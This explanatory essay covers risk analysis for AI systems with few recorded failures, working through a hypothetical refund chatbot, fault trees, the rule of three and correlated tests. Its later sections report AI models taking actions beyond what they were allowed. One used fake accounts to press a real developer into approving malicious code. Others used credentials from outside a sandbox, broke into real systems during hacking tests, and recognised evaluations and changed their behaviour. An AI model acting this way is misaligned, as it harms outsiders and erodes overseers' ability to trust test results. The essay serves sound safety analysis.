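# Qualitative and probabilistic risk analysis for AI systems with few recorded failures

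## Risk, probability and the problem of missing failure data

Risk analysis means working out what can go wrong with a system, how likely that is and how much harm would follow. Engineers use it to decide whether a reactor, an aircraft or a medical device is safe enough to operate, and where spending on safety would do the most good. Some industries define "safe enough" as a maximum failure rate. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) cites a US aviation rule under which failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. An aircraft flying continuously would have to average less than one such failure in about 114,000 years.

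New AI systems, such as chatbots built on large language models (LLMs, programs that produce text after training on very large amounts of it), rarely have the operating record needed to estimate failure rates. The failures their operators fear most may have happened seldom or never. Analysts can take two broad approaches. Qualitative analysis identifies, describes or ranks risks without numerical probabilities. Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) lists failure scenarios, gives each a probability and a consequence, and combines them. Where failure counts are missing, analysts using PRA have to base the probabilities partly on judgement.

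### Hazards, failures and the three questions

A hazard is a condition or behaviour of a system that can lead to harm. A failure is an event in which the system does something its users or operators need it to avoid. The consequence of a failure is the resulting harm, which analysts may count in money, injuries or deaths. The failure rate is the number of failures per unit of use, such as a conversation, a mile or a year.

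Risk includes the likelihood that a hazard will turn into harm. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, illustrate this with the ocean, which is a hazard to anyone who wants to cross it. The risk is large in a rowboat but small aboard the liner Queen Elizabeth. The liner is a safeguard, and adding safeguards reduces the risk, though never to zero.

For Kaplan and Garrick, analysing a risk means answering three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it happens? Each set of answers forms a triplet of scenario, likelihood and consequence, and they define the risk as the complete list of triplets.

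A critic can always object that the list of scenarios is incomplete, because it leaves out those nobody has thought of. Kaplan and Garrick accept this and add an "other" category for every scenario not yet imagined. The analyst must then ask what probability the evidence supports for that category, and the evidence always includes the fact that nothing in it has happened so far. This is stronger evidence the longer the system has run, so it counts for more with a reactor design that has operated for decades than with a chatbot in its second month.

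Many analysts shorten the list to a single figure. Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, give the usual formula for the total risk per year:

R = Σ fᵢcᵢ

Here fᵢ is the number of times event i happens in a year, cᵢ is the consequence of one such event, and Σ means adding up the products for every event on the list. If the consequences are in dollars, R is the expected loss in dollars per year.

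### A refund assistant

A hypothetical shop has a customer-service assistant that runs on a language model. The assistant handles 50,000 conversations a month, looks up customers' records and can issue refunds. About 50 times a month, or once in every 1,000 conversations, it pays a refund that the shop did not owe, at an average cost of $40. The other failure that concerns the shop is disclosure, in which a customer's records reach someone who should not see them. The shop has never seen a disclosure but expects one to cost $500,000. Its managers can say only that disclosures probably happen between once in ten years and ten times a year.

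| Failure | Times a year | Cost of each | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refund | 600 | $40 | $24,000 |
| Disclosure, lowest rate | 0.1 | $500,000 | $50,000 |
| Disclosure, highest rate | 10 | $500,000 | $5,000,000 |

The total therefore lies between $74,000 and just over $5 million, and better refund data would hardly narrow that range. Even at the lowest rate, the failure nobody has seen costs twice as much as the one the shop counts every month.

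The example also shows a weakness in the formula. If disclosures happened once in about 21 years, they would cost an average of $24,000 a year, the same as the wrong refunds. Yet a shop that can absorb 600 small losses a year might not survive one loss of $500,000. Kaplan and Garrick reject "probability times consequence" as a definition of risk because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. They prefer a curve that gives, for each size of loss, the chance of losing at least that much. The sum R is still useful for comparing average costs, but it is not a full measure of risk.

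### Event trees and fault trees

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used PRA on power plants since the 1970s, and its *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* describes the procedure. Analysts name the outcome they want to prevent and identify the initiating events that could lead to it. They estimate how often each initiating event occurs, then work out which combinations of further failures would have to follow for the outcome to occur. Multiplying the frequency of the initiating event by the probability of those further failures gives the frequency of the outcome.

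An event tree works forwards from an initiating event and branches wherever a safeguard may succeed or fail. Suppose the assistant wrongly approves 500 refunds a month. An automatic rule check stops 80% of them, and a staff member reviews the rest and stops half of those.

| Rule check | Staff review | Outcome | Share of wrong approvals | Times a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops it | Not needed | No payment | 0.8 | 400 |
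| Misses it | Stops it | No payment | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 | 50 |
| Misses it | Misses it | Wrong refund paid | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 | 50 |

The last line shows the 50 wrong refunds a month that appear in the accounts. The other 450 events are near misses, which could have caused a loss but did not. They reveal how heavily the shop depends on its two checks. The shop can fill in every number in this tree by counting.

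A fault tree runs the other way. The analyst starts from the unwanted outcome, the "top event", and asks what could have produced it, joining the causes with AND where all of them must occur and with OR where any one is enough. For disclosure, with rates that are guesses, a small tree might look like this:

```
Someone sees another customer's records
└─ OR
   ├─ AND
   │  ├─ assistant fetches the wrong record (2 a year)
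   │  └─ output filter misses it (1 time in 10)
   ├─ stored transcripts left open to the public (once in 20 years)
   └─ intruder takes over the chatbot platform (once in 20 years)
```

There are real examples of all three routes. In *Accounting Firm's AI Caught Telling Customers About Each Others' Financial Records*, Landymore relays a report that a customer of the software company Sage asked its assistant for recent invoices and got data from other customers' accounts. Sage took the assistant offline for several hours, called the issue minor and denied exposing any invoices. In *Lessons From A Chatbot Incident*, the security researcher Fowler describes finding about 3.7 million records from Sears Home Services, including chat transcripts and audio recordings, in three publicly accessible databases, an exposure that did not require a language model to malfunction. For the third route, Axios'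 *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026) describes researchers' finding that someone who compromised one chatbot on a Google platform could monitor its conversations and sometimes interfere with other chatbots in the same project.

The arithmetic follows the gates. The AND branch gives 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 disclosures a year, and the other two branches add 0.05 each, for a total of 0.3 a year and an expected cost of $150,000. (A leak of millions of transcripts would cost far more than one misdirected record, so a fuller analysis would give each branch its own consequence.)

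That multiplication assumes that the filter works as well on wrongly fetched records as it does in general. Suppose the login system sometimes attaches the wrong customer number to a conversation. The assistant then fetches the wrong record, and the filter, which compares the record with the same wrong number, finds no mismatch. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several safeguards at once. The correct rule, given in Paté-Cornell's *Quantitative Risk Analysis* (2025), is to multiply the probability of the first event by the probability of the second *given the first*. If every wrong fetch comes from the login fault, the filter misses all of them. The total then rises sevenfold, to 2.1 disclosures a year, and the expected cost rises with it to $1.05 million.

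A fault tree is useful even before anyone has estimated a rate. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that it also identifies the "minimal cut sets", the smallest combinations of events that are enough to cause the top event. The shop's tree has three, and two of them are single events, an open database and a hijacked platform. The managers can see that either one would lead to disclosure with no second safeguard to prevent it.

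### Two meanings of probability

The numbers in the two trees look alike but are of two kinds. "Half of the wrong approvals that reach staff get through" is a frequency, which is how often something happens over many trials. "Once in 20 years" for an intruder is a degree of belief, which is how strongly the evidence supports expecting an event. Statisticians and philosophers have argued for two centuries over which of these should be called "probability". Kaplan and Garrick hold that both camps are right about different ideas, and they call the first "frequency" and the second "probability".

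They use a lottery to give degrees of belief a fixed scale. Someone draws blindfolded from a well-mixed basket of 1,000 numbered coupons, and a probability of 0.632 is defined as the confidence a person has that the coupon's number will be 632 or lower. The same scale applies to events that will happen only once or have never happened. They describe probability in this sense as "the science of handling the lack of data", so they regard the complaint that there are too few data to use probability as a misunderstanding. They add that two rational people with the same evidence must arrive at the same figure. Real experts fall short of that ideal. Paté-Cornell warns that some are biased and some are unaware of the gaps in their knowledge.

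The two readings can also work together. *The Words of Risk Analysis* (Kaplan, 1997) distinguishes three ways to state a likelihood: a frequency for repeated events, a probability for a single event such as a mission to Mars, and a "probability of frequency" for events that could repeat but whose rate nobody has measured. Disclosure by the refund assistant belongs to the third kind. If the managers think rates of 0.1, 1 and 10 a year are equally likely, the average rate is 3.7 a year and the expected annual cost is $1.85 million. If they instead put 60% on the lowest rate, 30% on the middle one and 10% on the highest, which is equally consistent with what the shop has observed, the expected annual cost is $680,000.

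This reflects a distinction between random variation and lack of knowledge, which specialists call aleatory and epistemic uncertainty. Paté-Cornell explains it with a die. If the die is balanced, each face has a known probability of 1/6, but the next throw is still unpredictable. If the die may be loaded, the probabilities themselves are uncertain. Wrong refunds resemble the balanced die. If they occur independently at an average of 50 a month, most months will have between 36 and 64, and more data will not reduce that spread. Disclosures resemble the die that may be loaded, because their rate is uncertain and more evidence can reduce that uncertainty. The two kinds of uncertainty can also be hard to separate. Even if the true rate were exactly one disclosure a year, about 37% of years would have none by chance.

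### Why the counts are missing

Public records of AI failures do not fill the gap. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records of events involving AI agents, systems that act through software tools as well as produce text. Among the 336 records in which a generative system itself acted, 81 (24%) involved actual harm. This percentage depends on how many reports of each kind people published, so it is not the chance of harm. Across the whole registry, security disclosures and research demonstrations account for 285 records but only 5 cases of harm, while attacks in the wild and spontaneous failures account for 202 records and 179 cases. Nobody knows how many times the agents ran without incident, so the failures cannot be divided by a total number of runs to give a rate. Kumar and colleagues state that the registry cannot support estimates of failure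 rates.

The count of failures is also incomplete. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, points out that incident databases rely on media coverage, so they miss unreported events and over-represent large, English-speaking companies. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends going to the organisations that run the systems, whose audit data and logs of near misses could supply the missing totals. The refund shop already knows its total, 600,000 conversations a year, but unlike the registry it has no recorded failures. Even that zero may be wrong, since a customer who sees a stranger's records may never report it.

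For general-purpose systems, the first of the three questions is also hard. Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, in *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty*, observe that anyone can foresee people using a code-writing model to produce malware, but it is unclear how to assign a probability to this before large-scale release. Regulation has not settled the method, since the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "state of the art" risk modelling and Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what that is.

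Analysts disagree about how to handle risk when there are few recorded failures. Gutfraind and Bier recommend starting with qualitative strategies, such as layered defences and designs that fail safely, and shifting towards probabilistic methods as failure frequencies become available. Paté-Cornell argues for using probability even without statistics, because verbal judgements provide no rational basis for comparing risks and usually omit dependencies between failures. The NRC uses both numerical probabilities and qualitative engineering judgement to regulate nuclear plants, so the two approaches can be combined, but this does not settle how much weight to give a probability based on judgement alone.

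The shop needs the answer for only some decisions. Suppose a new safeguard would halve the rate of disclosures. If it costs $20,000 a year, it pays for itself even if disclosures happen only once in ten years, because it would then save $25,000 a year. The managers can buy it without settling on a probability. If it costs $200,000 a year, it pays for itself only if disclosures happen more than 0.8 times a year, which is within the range the managers cannot narrow. They then have to judge whether the true rate is above or below 0.8, and a run of months without a known disclosure may be the only direct evidence they have.

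## How much failure-free testing a low failure rate requires

Months without a known disclosure at the refund shop are evidence that disclosures are rare. Statisticians can calculate how strong this evidence is, and for rare failures it is much weaker than most people expect.

### The rule of three

Suppose that every conversation has the same small probability p of ending in a disclosure, and that the outcome of one conversation has no bearing on the next. The chance that one conversation is clean is 1 − p, so the chance that n in a row are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the less likely a long clean run becomes. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which the chance of such a run has fallen to 5%:

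(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the "rule of three". *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) retells an example that Hanley and Lippman-Hand published in 1983. A contrast agent used by radiologists caused a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the first 167 patients to receive a new agent had the reaction. The upper bound on the new agent's risk is 3/167, or 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old agent. Doctors would have needed 2,000 patients without a reaction to show that the new agent was at least as safe. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who have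 yet to see a disastrous complication, as long as n is above 30.

The 5% is a convention. *Detecting a single event* (Bland, 2013) uses 2.5%, which raises the bound to about 3.7/n. Using 1%, for a 99% bound, raises it to about 4.6/n.

At 50,000 conversations a month, the rule gives the shop these figures:

| Clean conversations | Time at full traffic | 95% upper bound on disclosures |
|---|---|---|
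| 3,000 | 2 days | 600 a year (50 a month) |
| 180,000 | 3.6 months | 10 a year |
| 1.8 million | 3 years | 1 a year |
| 2.25 million | 3 years 9 months | 0.8 a year |
| 18 million | 30 years | 0.1 a year |

The managers therefore learn nothing new from a pilot of 3,000 conversations with no disclosures. They already believed that disclosures happen at most ten times a year, and the pilot only rules out rates above 600 a year. The $200,000 safeguard is worth buying if disclosures happen more than 0.8 times a year, and ruling that out would take almost four years without a disclosure.

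A system that meets the target can also fail the test. If the assistant's true rate were one disclosure every two years, half the target of one a year, it would have only a 22% chance of going three years without a disclosure. A single disclosure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the shop would need about 2.85 million conversations, with no second disclosure, to support the same claim.

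The upper bound is also a poor substitute for an estimate. If the managers put the pilot's 600 disclosures a year into the cost formula, they get an expected loss of $300 million. Winkler and colleagues show that using an upper bound can even make a danger look less likely. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule of three for the false-positive rate put her chance of having the disorder at about 2%. Winkler and colleagues' best estimate of that rate, which drew on medical experts, put her chance at about 5%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* notes that the errors also build up when analysts combine several bounds. If the shop multiplied an upper bound on wrong fetches by an upper bound on filter misses, the result would be more pessimistic than the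 95% label suggests.

### One failure in a billion hours

By the rule of three, demonstrating that a system meets aviation's limit of one failure in a billion flight hours would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one aircraft. The limit is reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting it would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

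Butler and Finelli (1993), at NASA, analyzed a stricter case in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a program runs for about ten billion hours on average before it fails, so engineers testing one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for a failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the wait to 114 years, but budgets for such systems rarely cover more than ten copies.

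Testing can still take far too long if engineers fix each fault as it appears and project the improvement forwards. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from a real program, whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. On the fitted trend, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because faults that cause frequent failures show up early. The remaining faults rarely cause failures, so removing each one improves the program less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

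Redundancy can make a system much more reliable if its parts fail independently, but for very reliable systems testing cannot establish that they do. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, each version fails once in a million runs, and the system fails only when at least two versions fail together. If the failures are independent, that happens about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, which is the common-cause problem from the shop's fault tree. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson that Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs, and versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. If two versions failed together once in ten million hours, engineers could test for 100 years and probably never see it happen.

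The waiting time shrinks when engineers can test a system much faster than people use it. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a program receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years become 16 days. They set this case aside because flight controls handle ten or more inputs a second. The case fits a chatbot better, since the shop could simulate many customers at once and finish 1.8 million conversations in much less than three years.

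Looking back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agree in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubts are then about the test equipment and the "oracle", the person or program that decides whether each result was correct. If the oracle overlooks disclosures, any assistant will have a clean test record.

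The simulated customers must also resemble the real ones. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Testing it on 900 cats and 100 dogs gives an accuracy of 94%, while testing it on 100 cats and 900 dogs gives 86%. With Germany's proportions of cats and dogs, the accuracy is 90.7%. Similarly, if disclosures happen mainly to families who share an account, testing with a million simulated customers who have their own accounts will reveal very little about those disclosures.

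### Predicting the next clean period

The managers may care less about the failure rate than about whether next month will be clean. Littlewood and Strigini answer that question by treating the failure rate itself as uncertain. They start from a form of complete ignorance in which every rate is equally plausible, and update it on t₀ hours of running without a failure. The chance of a further t hours without a failure is then

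t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, the chance of no failure during t is one half. Someone who starts out knowing nothing and sees 1,000 hours without a failure should therefore put the chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours at one half. They would have to observe a billion failure-free hours before giving the same chance to a billion more.

For the shop, three clean years would mean a 97% chance that the next month is clean and a 50% chance that the next three years are. After the pilot of 3,000 conversations, the chance that the next 50,000 are all clean is only 6%. That figure comes mostly from the starting assumption, which treats a disclosure rate of one in two conversations as being as plausible as one in a million. Littlewood and Strigini themselves call the assumption unrealistic.

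They therefore asked what an observer would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 hours of testing without failure, that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure. In one of their examples, the observer had to give it a 46% chance before the test. The test raised that to 50%, so almost all of the confidence came from what the observer already believed.

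### When tests are not independent

All these calculations assume independent trials. Suppose the 3,000 pilot conversations were 100 scripts, each run 30 times, and every repeat of a script gave the same result. The shop would then have only 100 independent trials, and the upper bound would be 3% instead of 0.1%.

Failures in live use can also come in clusters. If the login system starts attaching wrong customer numbers, it may go on doing so until someone restarts it, and one disclosure then makes another likely. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, describe this with two numbers. One is x, the overall probability that a test fails. The other is λ, the probability that a failure is followed immediately by another. If λ equals x, the tests are independent. If λ is larger, failures cluster, and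 so do successes. The chance of n clean tests is

(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x))ⁿ⁻¹

The fraction is the probability that a failure follows a success. When λ equals x, the whole expression reduces to (1 − x)ⁿ, the starting point for the rule of three.

If λ is 0.9, disclosures arrive in bursts of ten on average. Bursts are ten times rarer than disclosures, so a clean run is much more likely, and the upper bound becomes roughly 30/n. Three clean years would be compatible with ten disclosures a year, the top of the managers' original range. The shop would need 30 clean years to bring the bound down to one a year.

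In the extreme case where λ is 1, every test has the same result as the one before, so the chance of a run without failures is 1 − x, whatever its length. A system with a failure probability of one in 10,000 would have a 0.9999 probability of passing every test, whether there were ten tests or ten million. Tests after the first would therefore provide no further information.

Few assessors would believe that tests are perfectly correlated, but Salako and Zhao show that even a small suspicion of correlation can greatly reduce the confidence that failure-free tests justify. They considered three hypothetical assessors, each 5% confident that the tests were positively correlated. For each assessor, they used conservative Bayesian inference to find the lowest confidence, consistent with the assessor's stated beliefs, that the probability of failure was below one in 10,000. As failure-free tests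 accumulated, the confidence from a standard Bayesian assessment, which assumes independence, approached certainty. The conservative figure stayed close to it at first, then peaked and fell towards zero.

Clean tests can reduce confidence because any fixed failure rate above zero eventually makes a long run of independent clean tests improbable, while perfect correlation never does. As the run grows, perfect correlation becomes the better explanation. It could arise, for example, because all the tests were easy or the oracle was broken. In the worst case, the system that passed these tests has a failure rate just above the limit. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives an example with 100,000 clean tests of a system that is certain to contain some faults. Assuming independence, the 99% upper bound on the failure rate is about one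 in 21,000. If the assessor initially gives positive correlation a probability of just 0.35%, the bound is one in ten.

These results are worst cases by design. Confidence falls to zero because the method assigns all of the suspected correlation to systems that miss the target. An assessor who thought some correlated systems might meet the target would retain some confidence. Salako and Zhao also find that assuming independence sometimes does little harm, particularly when the suspicion of positive correlation is very small. Independence is easiest to defend for a system that acts rarely and resets itself between uses. A few failures can even help confidence in the long run, since a perfectly correlated system could not produce a mixture of failures and successes.

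Beyond a certain point, then, the shop would learn more by checking its tests than by running more of them. For instance, it could plant fake disclosures in the transcripts and count how many the oracle catches.

### Evidence about how developers built the system

People who certify software rarely rely on testing alone. They also look at how the developers worked, how similar products have performed and whether anyone has proved parts of the design correct. Good evidence of this kind can greatly reduce the testing needed. In the contrast agent example, Winkler and colleagues imagine a doctor who expects the new agent to carry about the same risk as the old one and is 95% sure that it carries less than five times that risk. After the 167 patients without a problem, that doctor can be 95% sure that the risk is below 0.11%, compared with 1.8% under the rule of three.

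The doctor's confidence comes from long experience with a similar drug. Software developers seldom have evidence that strong. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has met its target on all n previous projects. If nothing else is known about the method, the chance that it succeeds on the next project is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 92% after ten successes out of ten. This estimate assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing measure of similarity between programs. Mathematical proofs apply only to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong.

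Regulators have responded in different ways. According to Littlewood and Strigini, aviation guidelines set no numerical limit on software errors and relied on good practice, while British nuclear guidelines told analysts never to assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needs a lower failure rate must use separate safety systems to achieve it. In 2011 they added that good practice is evidence that a program may contain no faults, not direct evidence of any particular failure rate, but they found little hard data on how well the recommended practices work.

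Allowing for the possibility that a system has no faults stops confidence from collapsing as clean tests accumulate. In their nuclear example, Salako and Zhao imagine an assessor who is 70% confident that a simple reactor protection system is free of faults. If the same assessor had a 5% belief in positive correlation, confidence would level off at about 93% under their formula.

This argument does not help with a trained model. Salako and Zhao say that nobody can expect driving software that relies on machine learning to be free of faults, and Wiesbrock says the same of AI systems in general. When a model mistakes a cat for a dog, there is no faulty line of code to correct. Records of similar systems are also of limited help. Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, found few analyses of AI reliability data and no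 universal measure of how reliable an algorithm is.

The shop could get the older kind of evidence for one component. The assistant fetches customer records through ordinary software, and a short program could block every request for a record that does not belong to the logged-in customer. Engineers can inspect such a program line by line and perhaps prove that it follows its specification. They would still have to show that the login system gives it the right customer number.

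## Why past failures may not predict an AI system's future ones

Suppose the shop gets through three years, or 1.8 million conversations, without a disclosure. The 95% upper bound for that period is then one disclosure a year. To apply the same bound to the fourth year, its managers have to assume that they know which failures to look for, that the assistant will stay the same, that future conversations will resemble past ones, and that nobody will adapt to the safeguards. If part of the record comes from tests, they must also assume that the assistant behaves the same way in tests as in use.

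### Analysts can list the possible failures in advance

Gutfraind and Bier base much of their case against PRA for new AI systems on analysts' inability to list every possible outcome beforehand. They grant that PRA is useful when analysts have clearly identified the outcomes to avoid and the main difficulty is estimating their probabilities. But it is hard to apply outside what the statistician Leonard Savage called a "small world", a setting where a complete list is possible. Unlike Kaplan and Garrick's basket of 1,000 numbered coupons, an assistant that answers free-form requests and acts through software tools is not a small world. Analysts cannot add up its total risk because their list of events would be incomplete.

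Jackson and colleagues contrast language models with nuclear and aerospace systems, where engineers can specify and bound the ways a system fails. Language models work in open-ended settings, and their decision logic is opaque. They can also fail in ways that hide the error, because a wrong answer can read as smoothly as a right one.

An incident in July 2026 shows that an AI system can fail in ways that are hard to list in advance. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, a model from the US company Anthropic. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and the testers had left internet access on, as was their normal practice at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the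 exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. It used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). A careful analyst might have listed an attack on a computer outside the exercise, but it is harder to foresee that the model would deceive a stranger under false names.

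The analyst may not need to foresee the exact event, though, if a broader category covers it. Jackson and colleagues describe a framework by Wisakanto and colleagues that searches for hazards by category. Assessors go through the system's capabilities, its domain knowledge, the actions its surroundings make possible and the areas of life it could affect. They ask how each could lead to harm, whether through the system's competence or incompetence, and how these factors interact. Then they trace paths forwards from the system to the harm and backwards from the harm to the system. They report risk bands instead of single probabilities and write down their assumptions. Jackson and colleagues, who include Wisakanto, call the method robust and defensible.

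Broad categories make the list more complete, but they also make past frequencies less useful. For example, "harm to outsiders" would cover both rude emails and stolen databases, but the number of rude emails is a poor guide to the number of stolen databases.

### The system stays the same

The behaviour of Anthropic's Mythos model changed a great deal between versions 5 and 5.2. Anthropic published the *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, and announced Mythos 5.2 five months later in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). It tested both versions in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment meant to contain whatever the model does. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting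 and less sandbox-breaking behavior*.

A forecast of the new version's behaviour based on the old version's record would have been too pessimistic by a factor of more than 12. But models from one company do not all differ in the same direction. In other tests, UK AISI found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview carried on with sabotage about twice as often as its Opus 4.6, while Opus 4.7 did not appear to do the same. If a new model changed the refund assistant's error rate by a factor of 12.6, the shop's 50 wrong refunds a month could fall to about 4 or rise to about 630. The supplier could cause this by replacing the model behind the assistant, even if the shop's engineers changed nothing.

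The consequences of a failure can change as well as its frequency. Pogorelec quotes an engineer at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, who said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the previous version's results in searches for security flaws. A model with those skills may leave its sandbox less often than its predecessor but do more damage when it does.

The safeguards around a model also change. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with stricter filters for cybersecurity and biology. In early testing, these filters blocked about 55% fewer requests than those on Fable 5.1, although Anthropic considers them equally robust. A failure rate measured on one version with one set of safeguards may therefore not apply to another product, even one built on the same model.

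Developers reply that successive models are similar enough for experience with one to be evidence about the next. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that experience with earlier models makes unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment unlikely in the current ones. A model is misaligned if it pursues aims its developers did not intend. The report also lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

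The reply is reasonable, since an old record can inform a new estimate if it is given less weight, and statisticians have ways of setting that weight. But the sandbox results show that the old record may need much less weight even after a minor version update.

### Test inputs resemble real use

Anthropic's search for other incidents shows how much a failure rate depends on which cases the analyst counts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet.

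Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. In August it found a fourth, from January, in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts, including many from tests unrelated to hacking. An automatic scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

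| Cases counted | Incidents | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's runs with Mythos 5 | 9 in 43 | about 1 in 5 |
| Anthropic's first search | 3 in 141,000 | 1 in 47,000 |
| Anthropic's wider search | 4 in 481 million | 1 in 120 million |

The highest and lowest rates differ by a factor of about 25 million. Part of the gap comes from definitions, since UK AISI's nine runs are those with any unsanctioned action that affected real people or organisations, while Anthropic counted break-ins. Most of it probably comes from the mix of tasks. A model summarising a document has little reason to break into anything, so adding millions of transcripts of such tasks lowers the rate without making the model safer.

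None of these rates applies directly to ordinary customer use. The models in all the hacking incidents ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models, and few customers ask a model to break into a computer system. UK AISI also cautions that it tests only a limited number of scenarios.

A mismatch between tests and use is partly a sampling problem, and the shop can correct for it by reweighting its test results to match its real customers, as in Wiesbrock's example of cats and dogs. Reweighting works only for differences that the shop has thought to record. Rewording a request can change a language model's chance of failure, so two conversations that the shop files under "refund for a late parcel" may carry quite different risks. Simulated deployment, in which developers test a model on realistic traffic, reduces the need to sort requests into categories,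 but it cannot include requests that customers have not yet thought of making.

### Nobody adapts to the safeguards

The shop's rule check stops 400 of the 500 refunds the assistant wrongly approves each month. Suppose the customers behind 200 of those 400 learn from being stopped what triggers the check, and reword their claims to avoid it. Staff now have 300 wrong approvals to review instead of 100. If they still stop half, the shop pays 150 wrong refunds a month instead of 50, so the failure rate has tripled even though the software hasn't changed.

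Gutfraind and Bier consider PRA especially impractical against adversaries who adapt. Security analysts do have numerical methods, and Jackson and colleagues describe the most mature, Factor Analysis of Information Risk. It breaks cyber risk down into how often attackers try, how vulnerable the target is and how much a successful attack costs. The analyst gives each factor a range of values and combines the ranges by simulation. But security specialists designed such methods for human attackers with fairly stable characteristics. According to Jackson and colleagues, the methods do not account for AI systems that attack on their own or for abilities that improve quickly.

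Adapting is not the same as behaving unpredictably, however. Attackers have aims, and game theory uses those aims to work out what they will do. Suppose that a dishonest customer gains $40 from a false claim that succeeds and loses $200 in store credit if a staff member catches it. If staff check a random one in five claims and always recognise a false one, the average result for the customer is

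0.8 × $40 − 0.2 × $200 = −$8

At any checking rate above one in six, cheaters lose more than they gain on average. The shop can calculate this threshold without knowing how many customers are dishonest, and customers who learn about the policy can't evade it, because the checks are random. Gutfraind and Bier write that game theory can guarantee security even against well-resourced opponents, though the analysis takes some skill.

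The guarantee depends on describing the opponent correctly. Someone using a stolen account has no store credit to lose and will cheat at any checking rate below 100%. The analyst therefore needs a list of possible attackers and their motives, which is no easier to complete than a list of failures. Gutfraind and Bier would include language models in the list of attackers, both as tools for intruders and as possible adversaries inside the system meant to contain them.

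### The system behaves in tests as it does in use

Some models can recognise when they are probably being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend.

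A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that possibility. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines a narrower measure used in Anthropic's own audits. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model treated the situation as a test and this affected a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1.

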